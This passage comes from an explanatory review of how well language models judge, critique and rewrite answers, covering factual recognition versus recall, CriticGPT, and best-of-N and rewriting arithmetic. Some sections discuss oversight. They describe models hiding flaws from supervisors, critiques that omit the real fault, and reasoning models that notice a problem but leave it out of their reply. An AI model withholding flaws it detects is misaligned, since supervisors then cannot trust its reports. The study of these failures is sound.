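The design of the trials explains much of this contrast. When solving, the models had to reply with only truth values, and the researchers had switched off their extended thinking. When checking, they were told to go through every condition and could use up to 4,096 tokens to do so. In a third version of the trials, they had to give a one-word verdict without showing any working, and ten of the twelve did about as well as chance. Most of the models therefore probably couldn't recognise the bad proposals when answering immediately, as they were when they repeated them. A program can check up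 to 84 conditions with little computation, but a model that must answer immediately can't go through them one at a time.

The high rejection rates also call for some caution, because the trials that allowed working included only invalid proposals. A model that always replied "invalid" would have scored 100%. Kawada and Kellis also tested the models on individual conditions using a fairer measure, balanced accuracy, and eleven models scored between 67% and 100%.

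Two other results are better evidence that a model can reach a verdict and not act on it. Gemma-4-31B's one-word verdicts had a balanced accuracy of 68%, so it could tell good proposals from bad ones to some extent without writing out any working. It still repeated 97% of the proposals it had rejected this way. The researchers also ran physics and biology tasks in which the models could write out their working before answering. Ten of the twelve typically wrote no more than 33 tokens of working, but Gemma-4-31B was an exception. It repeated wrong proposals 93% of the time when it had to answer directly, 45% when its working was short and 21% when its working was long.

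A developer can't assume that a model will check an answer just because it can. To avoid relying on the model to do this, a developer can run the check as a separate request, give the model room to write out its reasoning, and have a program act on the verdict.

The study does not directly test self-critique, because the researchers supplied the proposals. But its arithmetic trials suggest that a model would be especially likely to accept its own mistakes. Kawada and Kellis sampled 48 answers to each sum to find the model's most common wrong answer, then supplied that number as a proposal. Gemma-4-31B accepted it 65% of the time, compared with 6% for similar wrong numbers that it had not produced.

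## Factual accuracy: recognising a truth the model fails to produce

A reader who can't remember who wrote *Middlemarch* may still say yes at once to "Was it George Eliot?" and no to "Was it Elizabeth Gaskell?" Producing the name is recall, and telling the right name from a wrong one is recognition. If a language model recognises facts that it fails to recall, it could remove some of its own false statements without consulting a reference work. But in self-critique the model can only judge the names it has written itself, whereas the reader was given George Eliot's name by someone else.

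Facts are also hard to check by reasoning. A judge can redo a sum or check a Sudoku grid, but it can rarely work out an author from a title. Without a source, it has to rely on what the model retained from training, so it can't recover a fact that the model never learned, as with the birthdays in Kalai and colleagues' theorem. With a source, it can read the answer instead of remembering it. Kadavath and colleagues asked a model which state's rodeo hall of fame dated from 2013, and the model's estimated chance of answering correctly was 18%. When they placed a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, the estimate rose to 78%.

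### Asking a model about its own answers

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested models with up to 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The models answered trivia questions, sums and programming problems, then estimated the probability that a given answer was correct, called P(True). Answers that the largest model rated above 50% were right far more often than its answers overall. The gap grew with model size, which the researchers took as a sign that models improve faster at judging answers than at writing them.

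The models needed worked examples in the prompt to do this well. Without them, P(True) usually stayed close to 50% and was a poor guide to how often the answers were right. Models of every size were also better at sorting smaller models' answers into right and wrong than at sorting their own. The researchers suggest that a model's own mistakes may lie close to its boundary between plausible and implausible, or that the model may be overconfident about them.

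The comparison pools answers to different questions, so a judge can do well on it just by rejecting answers to the hard questions, even if it can't tell right from wrong answers to any single question.

Models can learn to spot hard questions without seeing an answer. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. The training target was the share of the model's 30 attempts at a question that were right. When a trivia question that the 52-billion-parameter model usually got right was paired with one it usually got wrong, the first received the higher score 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

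P(IK) seems to largely reflect how hard a question is for anyone. The researchers compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, trained on different text. On 650 questions that only A answered correctly, A's average P(IK) was 46% and B's was 41%. On 826 questions that only B answered correctly, B's average was 48% and A's was 41%. P(IK) therefore did depend on each model's own knowledge, but the average gap was only about six points.

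A model's claims about what it knows can also be inconsistent with its answers. In an example from *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), a model correctly named lignite when asked which type of coal is brown and fibrous. When the same question began with "Do you know the answer?", the model claimed ignorance. On another question, it admitted ignorance when asked directly but invented a detailed answer when asked whether it knew. Training for consistency removed the mismatch in both examples.

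### Almost no gain on Natural Questions

Song and colleagues expected self-improvement to work poorly on factual questions. They reasoned that a model can answer such a question only if it has trained on the fact, so judging its own answers should add little. To test this, they used 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. Each model scored its own sampled answers by the probability it gave to the word "Correct". They then kept either the top-scoring fifth of the answers to each question or every answer that scored above 0.8.

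| Qwen-2 model | Answers correct | Gain from keeping the top fifth | Gain from the fixed cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 6.5% | −0.06 points | −0.05 points |
| 1.5B | 13.9% | +0.04 points | +0.02 points |
| 7B | 29.1% | +0.79 points | −0.05 points |
| 72B | 41.5% | +0.28 points | −0.05 points |

The Qwen-1.5 and Llama-2 families did no better. None of the 14 models gained as much as a point, and Llama-2 13B lost 2.3 points with the fixed cut-off. Unlike the 2022 comparison, this measure calculates the gain for each question before averaging, so a judge gets no credit for spotting the hard questions. This difference in method alone could explain much of the gap from Kadavath's encouraging results. In Jiang and colleagues' TriviaQA tests, most models also chose among their own answers no better than at random.

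The null result comes from only one way of asking for the verdict, and that method was less dependable than written reasoning in the mathematics tests. However, the same kind of score gave the largest model, Qwen-2 72B, a gain of 2.4 points on GSM8K.

The marking may also have slightly understated the gain, because an answer counted as right only if it appeared on the dataset's list. Rodriguez and colleagues give the example of "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", which are two names for the same condition. If the list contained only one, a judge that chose the other would lose marks for a correct verdict.

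### Teaching models invented facts

Researchers seldom know how often a real fact appeared in a model's training data. Davidson and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing 150 facts in areas such as medicine, politics and religion. One was that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They wrote ten differently worded sentences for each fact and trained eight models on them: a smaller and a larger version of each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2.

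After each pass through the sentences, the researchers asked the model to name the cure, to confirm that Hoibalbali was the cure, and to reject a false cure. None of these questions appeared in training, so the model had to apply what it had learned from plain statements. When the model had to judge an answer, they asked both whether the answer was correct and whether it was incorrect, so that a tendency to agree would not improve its score.

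In all eight models, recognition developed before recall. For a while, a model could judge an invented fact with accuracy well above chance but almost never produce it. More training usually closed this gap, and larger models closed it faster, but Phi-4 Mini still had a gap at the end of training. The training loss, the usual measure of how well a model is learning its text, fell steadily throughout and did not show when the gap opened or closed.

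The researchers asked the models whether Hoibalbali cures real diseases such as malaria, to check whether they had simply learned to say yes to any question about it. Accuracy on these control questions stayed close to its starting level, so the models had learned something about the particular pairing.

Recognition also lasted longer than recall. When training moved on to about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts, recall of the invented facts collapsed. Recognition declined more slowly and then levelled off, remaining higher in the larger models and in those trained on the facts for longer. A plausible reason is that even a faint association between a drug and a disease can change a yes-or-no answer, whereas the model needs a much stronger one to produce "Hoibalbali" unprompted.

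The set-up was artificial in that the sentences stated each fact outright, which ordinary text often doesn't, and the models had already finished their main training. Davidson and colleagues think the cleaner, denser sentences make their results a conservative estimate of the effect, but they haven't tested for it during a model's main training.

### Who supplies the right answer

Davidson and colleagues attribute the apparent contradiction between the two findings to how much a model has read about each fact. In their account, a model that has read too little about a fact can neither recall nor recognise it. With more reading it can recognise the fact, and with still more it can also recall it. They suggest that Natural Questions shows no gap because the models had read enough about its facts to do both. That can't be the whole explanation, since Qwen-2 72B got 59% of its answers wrong.

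The other difference is in the answers under judgement. In the invented-fact experiments, the researchers put the right answer in front of the model. On Natural Questions, the model saw only answers it had written. This matters at every level of learning:

| How well the model has learned the fact | Recall | Recognition | Gain from filtering its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly at all | No | No | None, because every answer is wrong |
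| Partly | No | Yes | None, because there is no right answer to keep |
| Thoroughly | Yes | Yes | None, because there is no wrong answer to remove |

In the middle row, a test that supplies the answer finds a large gap, while a test that filters the model's own answers finds none, and both results are correct. The best-of-two gain, *p*(1 − *p*)(*T* + *N* − 1), is zero whenever *p* is 0 or 1, however good the judge. Filtering can therefore help only with facts that the model gets right on some attempts and wrong on others, and only if the model can tell those attempts apart.

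### Right answers that never come up

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a model loses because the right answer never appears among its attempts. The researchers used about 1,700 questions on four subjects: a person's spouse, a book's author, the company that made a product and the label an artist recorded for. They chose these subjects because the answers are hard to guess and each question has only one correct answer. They tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each model generated 1,000 answers to every question at a temperature of one, plus one answer using the most likely token at each step. If the correct answer from the dataset was not among them, the researchers added it.

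They define knowledge by how well a score ranks the candidates. For a question *q*, let Ω be all the pairs of a right answer *a* and a wrong answer *ã*, and let *S* be the score:

$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\big]$$

*K* is the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher than the wrong one. A model counts as knowing the fact perfectly when *K* is 1. Ranking is a stricter test than rejecting a doubtful answer, because a judge might detect that the model is unsure of an answer without being able to identify the right one.

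The researchers compared scores that anyone can read from the model's output with a score from a probe, a simple classifier that reads the numbers a model computes internally while processing a question and an answer. They trained the probe on other questions, with answers labelled right or wrong. The methods can give very different scores, as they did for Gemma on the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.

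| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs ranked correctly** | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

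"Volvo Buses" scores far higher on P(True) than on writing probability, so asking the model for a verdict reveals information that its writing doesn't. But "BMW Group" gets exactly the same P(True) score, and "BMW" scores nearly as high, so a filter based on these verdicts would let through the wrong answer the model is most likely to write. Only the probe gets every pair right, and the model doesn't use a probe when it writes or judges answers.

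P(True) ranked answers better than writing probability for every model and subject, and the probe did better still. On average, the probe's *K* was 40% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best output-based score. The difference was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. Adding the missing answers does put writing probability at a disadvantage, because an answer that never came up in 1,000 attempts must have a very low probability of being written.

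In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model hadn't written it once in 1,000 attempts. In some of these cases, the model had written another version that the researchers also accepted. For example, Gemma never wrote "Volvo Buses", but it did write "Volvo". Excluding questions where the model had written any correct version, the figure was still 7.2%.

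Next, the researchers chose one answer to each question by several methods. The figures are averages over the three models.

| How the answer was chosen | Correct |
|---|---|
| Likeliest token at each step | 21.2% |
| Random sample | 13.3% |
| Most common sample | 22.0% |
| Sample with the highest writing probability | 22.3% |
| Sample with the highest probe score | 23.7% |
| Highest probe score, with the correct answer added if missing | 32.0% |
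| Perfect judge of the samples | 44.3% |

The probe gains more than ten points over a random sample, but taking the most common answer gains nearly nine of those points without any judging. The probe therefore adds little beyond that, even though it is trained on labelled data, which ordinary self-critique lacks.

For about 56 of every 100 questions, none of the samples contained a correct answer, so no filter could have helped. For another 20 or so, the samples included a correct answer but the probe did not select it. Poor recall and poor judging both lowered accuracy substantially. Adding the missing answers fixed only part of the recall problem, raising accuracy by about eight points, and the researchers had to know those answers already. To get this gain on its own, a model would need a way to generate candidates that it almost never writes.

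### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

The models that learned the invented facts had at most 14 billion parameters, and those that wrote 1,000 answers to each question had at most nine billion. Davidson and colleagues also tested commercial models from the GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 families. They couldn't control what these models had read, so they picked facts that the press covers to different degrees, dating from 2002 to 2024:

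- **Share prices:** the daily closing level of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. False versions were off by up to 2%.
- **Basketball scores:** results from the NBA, the top American league. False versions changed the scores by one to ten points.
- **Lottery numbers:** winning numbers in the Mega Millions lottery. False versions changed two of the five main numbers.

The pattern was the same as for the invented facts. Models often could neither recall nor recognise facts about older events, or could only recognise them, while for more recent events recall caught up with recognition. This happened earliest for share prices, which get the most coverage, and later for basketball. For lottery numbers, recall did not fully catch up in any year. The table averages the results over the three kinds of fact, with the models set to reason only briefly.

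| Model | Facts stated correctly | True statements accepted | False statements rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 30% | 71% | 54% |
| GPT 5.4 Nano | 0% | 49% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% |

Davidson and colleagues report that the gap widens in smaller models, but for this comparison they subtract the first column from the average of the other two, without correcting for guesses. GPT 5.4 Nano has the widest gap by that measure, at 39 points, even though its verdicts were worse than random guessing: it accepted only 49% of true statements and about 71% of false ones. Nano also declined to answer many of the open questions, whereas no model declined to give a verdict. The other five models' verdicts were clearly useful, with *T* + *N* between 1.25 and 1.65.

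A higher reasoning setting did not help GPT 5.4 recall more facts, and it still stated 45% of them correctly. It accepted more true statements (90%) but rejected slightly fewer false ones (61%). Some of the reasoning had little to do with memory. On one lottery question, Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted the numbers after reasoning that statements in such prompts usually match the record. On another, it rejected the numbers after reasoning that they were probably made up to test for hallucination.

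GPT 5.4 stated the scores of basketball games from around 2013 correctly 50% of the time. When asked to judge a given score, it accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about a score, and Alice is right. If the model's two verdicts are independent, it accepts only Alice's score 0.8 × 0.88 = 70% of the time and only Bob's 0.2 × 0.12 = 2.4% of the time. Otherwise it accepts both or neither. Having the model check both scores is therefore much better than asking it for the score directly.

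The advantage depends on Alice having supplied the right score. If GPT 5.4 filtered one answer of its own per game at the same rates, it would keep 46% of its answers, and 87% of those would be right. That would justify declining the other questions, but it wouldn't produce the missing scores. The estimate is also optimistic, because it assumes that the model's own mistakes are as easy to reject as scores altered at random, and Kadavath's results suggest that they are harder to reject.

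### Accepting both the old fact and the new one

When facts change, models also update what they recognise as true less well than what they recall. After the eight models had learned the invented facts, Davidson and colleagues rewrote the training sentences with new answers and continued training. When asked an open question, the models switched to the new answer and almost stopped giving the old one. But when the researchers proposed the old answer, the models still called it correct, as they did the new one. The researchers call this a "multi-verse" state.

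None of the new sentences said that the old answer was wrong. Real updates often omit this too. A news report that a company has appointed Ms Okafor as chief executive may not mention that Mr Lind no longer has the job. A model that reads it could name Okafor when asked who the chief executive is, but still accept Lind when checking an answer.

For such a fact, the model writes better than it judges, which is the reverse of the usual gap. A judge that accepts both names has *T* = 1 and *N* = 0, so filtering gains nothing. It can't remove an outdated name from an old draft, or from an answer in which the model reverts to it. However, the researchers asked about each answer separately, so a judge that saw the two names together might still prefer the current one.

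The commercial models showed a milder version of this with the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs in the United States. The researchers asked whether a song had held a certain position in a certain week. Some false statements used a random song from the top ten, and others a song that had held the same position a few weeks earlier or later. For both GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, the odds of rejecting a false statement were about 40% lower when the song came from a neighbouring week, after adjusting for the year and the number of weeks.

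This is weaker evidence than the invented facts, because each old chart position was true in its own week. The models may have remembered the song and its position but confused the date. The errors were most common for songs from the week just before or after. Gemini 3 Flash accepted songs from earlier and later weeks about equally often, while GPT 5.4 was more likely to accept a song from an earlier week.

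## From a verdict to a stated flaw

A model that correctly rejects an answer may still be unable to state what is wrong with it. Saunders and colleagues argue that models will often be better at judging answers than at criticizing them, because a verdict can rest on many weak clues that are hard to put into words. They give the example of telling a photograph of a cat from one of a dog, which almost anyone can do but few could explain.

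Some of those clues have nothing to do with a flaw. Several people wrote summaries for that study, and a model might learn to recognise one writer by style. If that writer's summaries often had faults, the model could mark down the next one without finding anything wrong in it. The verdict would be right more often than chance, but no useful critique could support it.

Weak judges may often reach correct verdicts without good reasons. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), models judged answers after reading other models' arguments about them. Reviewers classed 30–75% of one weak judge's correct rejections as lucky, because the judge had not done the work that would justify them.

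A test of the second premise must therefore grade the reasons as well as the verdicts. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tests whether judges notice that an answer cites a document that has been replaced by a newer one. A judge gets credit only if it names the document and says that it has been replaced, so reporting a content error in the same document gets no credit. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) applies a similar rule to pairs of answers, one of which contains a planted error. A reason fails if it only praises the better answer or names an error other than the planted one.

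A critique can also be correct but trivial. In one example from Saunders and colleagues, the question was why Mike Pompeo, then US Secretary of State, had called for a more limited view of human rights. The model's summary misspelled "principles" as "principals", and all five of the model's distinct critiques were about that word. Two proposed adding a letter, which would not have fixed the spelling. None addressed whether the summary explained Pompeo's reasons.

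### Training a model to criticise

For their main task, Saunders and colleagues paid people to write more than 6,000 questions and summaries about some 2,000 short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages. Each question asked for a summary of one topic in the passage. After a model had trained on the human-written summaries, people criticised the summaries it wrote, and in a final round they marked its critiques as helpful or unhelpful. The training set for this task had about 15,000 critiques and 42,000 judgements of whether a critique was helpful.

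Each model learned all its tasks together, so a gap between its writing and its criticism could not come from training the writer and the critic on different facts.

Summaries have no answer key, so the researchers added four tasks that a program could mark:

| Task | Answer | Critique |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | The sum of two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value |
| 3-SAT | Values that satisfy every condition | A condition that the values break |
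| Alphabetical order | A sorted list of words | A missing or extra word, or two neighbours in the wrong order |
| Reading comprehension | Answers to several multiple-choice questions | A question with a wrong answer, and the right answer |

For example, if a model gives 1,505,629 as the sum of 505,579 and 900,050, a correct critique is that the sixth digit from the right should be 4.

### Helping people find flaws

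The researchers then asked people to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques by the best model, ranked by its own estimate of their helpfulness, and could adopt or edit any of them. Each summary came from the same model, a person doing the task honestly, or a person trying to include a serious flaw that would be hard to spot.

People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws. They found at least one flaw in 78% of the model's summaries, up from 54% without critiques, and their average rating of those summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Most of the extra flaws were minor, but people also found more major and critical ones.

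People might adopt false critiques, so a longer list of flaws isn't necessarily better. The researchers could check for this because the writer of each misleading summary had recorded its planted flaw. People found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% of the time without them. The writers also reviewed the reported flaws, and accepted 71% of those found with the critiques and 73% of those found without them.

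The critiques therefore helped people find real flaws without making their reports much less accurate. But even with help, people missed more than half of the planted flaws. The task was also fairly easy and took people about ten minutes at most, so the experiment doesn't show how much critiques would help with work that people can barely check.

### Judging against criticising

These results don't show whether the model states every flaw it detects. Saunders and colleagues tested this by measuring the discrimination-critique gap, which compares how well the model's verdicts identify the better of two answers with how well its critiques do after a person has checked them. On the four artificial tasks, a program checked the critiques instead.

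Selecting answers by verdict worked better than selecting them by critique for summaries and 3-SAT. Critiques worked better for addition and reading comprehension and, according to an appendix to the paper, for alphabetical order. On summaries, the gap was about the same in small and large models. It may have shrunk with model size on most of the artificial tasks, but it grew on reading comprehension.

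The comparison favours critiques because the person or program throws out the false ones. A model can guess at a flaw, and a wrong guess costs it nothing. Suppose that 40% of a model's answers are right and that its critiques identify a real flaw in 60% of the wrong ones. The check prevents any right answer from losing marks, so *T* = 1 and *N* = 0.6. By the earlier formula, the gain from choosing between two answers is

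$$p(1-p)(T+N-1) = 0.4 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 = 14.4\%$$

The judge from the earlier example, with *T* = 0.8 and *N* = 0.7, gains only 12 points. It rejects more wrong answers than the critic does, but nobody corrects its false alarms. Saunders and colleagues suspect that the critic's advantage in having its false alarms corrected explains the reversed results, though they did not investigate further. The critic has this advantage only when a person supervises the model.

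In a related test without the human check, the largest model had to tell honest summaries from misleading ones. The researchers sampled several critiques of each summary and used the highest helpfulness score the model gave any of them as evidence against the summary. Accuracy improved with more critiques but seemed to level off below the model's accuracy when it gave a direct verdict. The researchers suggest that the helpfulness score may have favoured small complaints over serious flaws.

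The gap on summaries could mean that the model detected flaws it couldn't describe, but it could also come from clues such as a writer's style. The 3-SAT result is better evidence for the first explanation, because the answers came from a model and had no human style to recognise. The judge apparently detected that a set of values was wrong more reliably than the critic found a condition it broke.

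Using critiques to pick the best of four summaries gave better results than picking the best of two, but picking the best of eight may have been worse than picking the best of four, though the data are noisy. If the decline is real, over-optimisation is a likely cause. Eight summaries are more likely to include one with a serious flaw that the critic misses, and that summary can then beat a better one whose small flaw the critic described.

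### Flaws that never reach the supervisor

Suppose a model gives a program a low score because of a security hole, but its critique mentions only badly named variables. The model's supervisor doesn't find out about the hole. The low score might prompt a closer review, but it doesn't show where to look or whether a flaw caused the score. OpenAI considered this problem particularly important for models that might try to mislead their supervisors or hide information.

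Training could make the problem worse. Saunders and colleagues consider a model that can write good answers but can't always explain why a worse one is worse. People who rely on its critiques won't penalise those worse answers, so training won't discourage them. But people could also learn things from critiques that their own labels leave out. If nobody knows about a common type of security hole, human labels won't train a judge to reject it, but a critic might describe an example that a person could confirm.

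More recent work has looked for errors that models correct without mentioning them. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic mistakes, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into models' reasoning and let the models continue. In one problem, the reasoning then arrived at $20, but the model gave the correct final answer of $18. On GSM8K problems, three versions of DeepSeek-R1 reached the correct answer without correcting the mistake in their written reasoning 55–78% of the time, and corrected it there less than 6% of the time.

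The models rarely did this with their own mistakes. When no errors were inserted, the smallest R1 model's reasoning reached a wrong result on 17.5% of the problems, and its final answer was right in only about one in nine of those cases. Tests with inserted errors may therefore overstate how much a model knows about its own mistakes.

Models can also note a flaw while reasoning and then leave it out of their reply. In *MMPCBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models questions with contradictions, missing information or other faults, many of them involving images. Without being told to look for faults, the models pointed one out only 33% of the time on average. GPT-5.1 did so 32% of the time, but when it did, its diagnosis scored 1.79 out of 2. Reasoning models often identified the fault while reasoning but then answered as if the question were sound. The faults were in users' questions,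 not in the models' own answers, and the models might have pointed out more of them if explicitly asked for a critique.

### CriticGPT

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports results for CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to review code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug. They then rated several critiques of the altered code. Because they already knew what was wrong, they could easily see which critiques had caught it. The researchers trained a second model to predict these ratings and trained CriticGPT to write critiques that this model would rate highly.

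One programming task was to write a function that opens files only inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path started with that name. CriticGPT's critique was that files in a folder with a similar name, such as "/safedir2", would also pass. This kind of critique helps a supervisor because it identifies a serious fault that anyone can confirm with a single example.

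CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. For bugs ChatGPT had produced itself, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), people who reviewed code with CriticGPT's help outperformed those without it 60% of the time.

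But CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist and complained about trivial matters. It did so less often than ordinary ChatGPT, but much more often than people did. An invented bug can be worse than no critique, since it may persuade a reviewer to reject correct code.

Invented bugs are hard to eliminate because a critique that lists more problems is more likely to include the real one, but also more likely to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues managed this trade-off by generating 28 candidate critiques and scoring each by its predicted rating plus an adjustable bonus for every problem it listed. A larger bonus made the critiques more thorough but added false claims. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as the model alone, with fewer invented ones.

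The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, people who read the critique lowered the answer's rating substantially in 24% of cases. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without critiques, the rating dropped substantially in 6% of cases. The difference probably overstates how much reading a critique helps, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, which were probably worse on average.

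None of these tests measured how many bugs CriticGPT detected but did not report. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so the rates at which it caught and invented bugs are weak evidence about current models.

### Critiques that a writer can use

A critique can be accurate without helping anyone fix the answer. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) studies a similar problem in explanations of why a request was refused. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant because of both low income and an unpaid debt. An explanation that mentions only the income is true, but earning more would not get the applicant the loan.

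Three model judges rated such explanations. When asked whether the stated reasons were correct, they gave 84–89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. These ratings barely distinguished explanations that would work from those that wouldn't. Given one of each, the judges rated the one that would work higher only 56–62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When asked whether acting on the explanation would succeed, GPT-6 Luna rated the one that would work higher 97% of the time and Gemma-4-31B 92%, but Qwen3.8-27B only 67%. A developer who wants useful critiques should therefore ask the judge what would happen if someone followed them.

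The answer also depends on which model has to follow them. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) compared small and large models as critics and as writers on 1,000 writing tasks. The table gives the range of score changes across its comparisons, on ten-point scales.

| Change | Rated quality of the critique | How fully the writer followed it | Improvement in the text |
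|---|---|---|---|
| Larger critic, same writer | +0.10 to +0.33 | −0.22 to +0.04 | +0.02 to +0.15 |
| Larger writer, same critique | No change | +1.00 to +1.76 | +0.31 to +0.56 |

Larger critics wrote critiques that sounded better but hardly helped a given writer. In one task, the writer had to revise a martial-arts story so that calligraphy shaped its characters and conflict. An 8-billion-parameter critic listed a few separate changes, such as adding a former rival, and the writer made most of them. A 32-billion-parameter critic proposed a redesign that tied together the symbolism, the rival's story, the climax and the ending. The judge rated this critique higher, at 9.00 against 8.33, but the writer carried out only scattered parts of it. The writer scored 3.50 for following the larger critic's critique, compared with 8.75 for the smaller critic's.

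A writer can also improve a text on a second attempt without using the critique. To separate these effects, Kim and colleagues trained a critic to give feedback that one particular writer could act on, then varied what the writer received. On a 100-point scale, the text improved by 2.78 points with the right critique, 1.01 with general advice, 0.97 with no critique and 0.55 with a critique of a different text. The specific content of the critique therefore accounted for most of the gain, at least as measured by the benchmark's automatic evaluator.

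A critique that suits a weak writer may not be the best one for a supervisor. The supervisor needs to know about the most serious flaw even if the model can't fix it, and training a critic only on successful revisions could discourage it from raising such flaws. Conversely, a critic can find the error but give poor advice, as in a *Critique-RL* (2025) example where the revised answer was still wrong.

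### Omissions

Some flaws are hard to state because the critic has to come up with what is missing. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models 15 words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". The models either judged the words one at a time or listed all that fitted the rule. From the smallest to the largest Qwen2.5 model, the F1 score rose from 60 to 77 for judging and from 26 to 48 for listing. The models did understand the rules, because when three of them wrote the rule as a short program instead, running the program gave scores of 98 to 100.

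The researchers then had models review lists of synonyms. Some lists contained two wrong words, and others were missing two correct ones. Qwen2.5-14B caught 86% of the wrong words but restored only 15% of the missing ones. The 72B model restored 38%, but it also proposed more than five unsupported additions per complete list. Even when GPT-5.1 could see all 15 candidate words, it did not restore missing words at a clearly higher rate than it added words to complete lists.

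A reviewer can check a wrong entry by reading it, but has to think of a missing entry before checking for it. Rounds of review that only delete errors leave every omission in place. Training may help models find omissions. After Saunders and colleagues trained models on thousands of critiques written by people, most of the models' critiques of summaries were about missing information.

Omissions matter for judging because developers increasingly ask models to write the answer keys and tests that other models' work must pass. The Qwen2.5 models could judge whether a program was correct with F1 scores of 74 to 90, but the tests they wrote accepted only 19–42% of correct programs. The cause differed from that in the word lists. When Chen and colleagues examined one model's tests, most of the faulty ones ran properly but specified the wrong expected output. The tests still excluded valid answers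 that the same model could often recognise.

These models had to respond without reasoning first. With reasoning, GPT-5.1's score for listing words rose from 67 to 98, about the same as its score for judging them. Reasoning helped less consistently with writing tests. It reduced Claude Opus 4.8's gap from 27 points to 10 but did not help GPT-5.1.

Running each set of tests on a program already known to be correct worked better. For the Qwen2.5 models, discarding every set that rejected this program cut the rejection rate for correct programs from 58–81% to about 5% or less, but it also discarded most of the tests. The researchers could repair many of these by replacing the wrong expected outputs with the known program's outputs, which raised the share of Qwen2.5-14B's test sets that passed the check from 21% to 69%.

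## Choosing and rewriting answers

A developer can use a model's judgements to improve its answers without retraining it. The two main methods are choosing among several answers and rewriting one. Both take extra computation, so a fair test compares them with other ways of using it.

In best-of-*N*, the developer keeps whichever of *N* answers the judge scores highest. The model can write all *N* at once, because no answer depends on another. The result can't be better than the best answer in the batch.

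Rewriting takes four steps:

1. The model writes an answer.
2. Given the question and the answer, the model writes a critique.
3. Given all three texts, the model writes a new answer.
4. The judge compares the two answers, and the developer keeps the better one or goes back to step 2.

Rewriting can produce answers that sampling would miss. A critique like the one in the king Steve example can lead to a summary that mentions Minecraft, even if the model's first drafts almost never do. But a rewrite can also repeat mistakes from the draft. One round uses three calls to the model before the comparison, so it should be compared with choosing among at least three fresh answers. Many systems leave out step 4 and always keep the rewrite.

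### How rewriting damages right answers

Suppose the model rewrites only the answers that its judge rejects and keeps every rewrite. As before, a share *p* of the first answers is right, and the judge accepts a share *T* of the right answers and rejects a share *N* of the wrong ones. Let *f* be the share of wrong answers that a rewrite fixes and *b* the share of right answers that it breaks. Accuracy then changes by

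$$(1-p)\,N f \;-\; p\,(1-T)\,b$$

The first term counts the wrong answers that rewriting corrects, and the second counts the right answers that it makes wrong. A good model starts with many more right answers than wrong ones, so rewriting has more chances to introduce errors than to correct them.

Filtering with the judge that has *T* = 0.8 and *N* = 0.3 slightly improved the accuracy of a writer that was right 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 answers, this judge rejects 180 right ones and 30 wrong ones. If the model rewrites the rejected answers, breaking half of the right ones and fixing a third of the wrong ones, it loses 90 right answers and gains 10, so accuracy falls from 90% to 82%. If the developer has the model rewrite all 1,000 answers, the same rates lose 450 right answers and gain 33, and accuracy falls to 48%.

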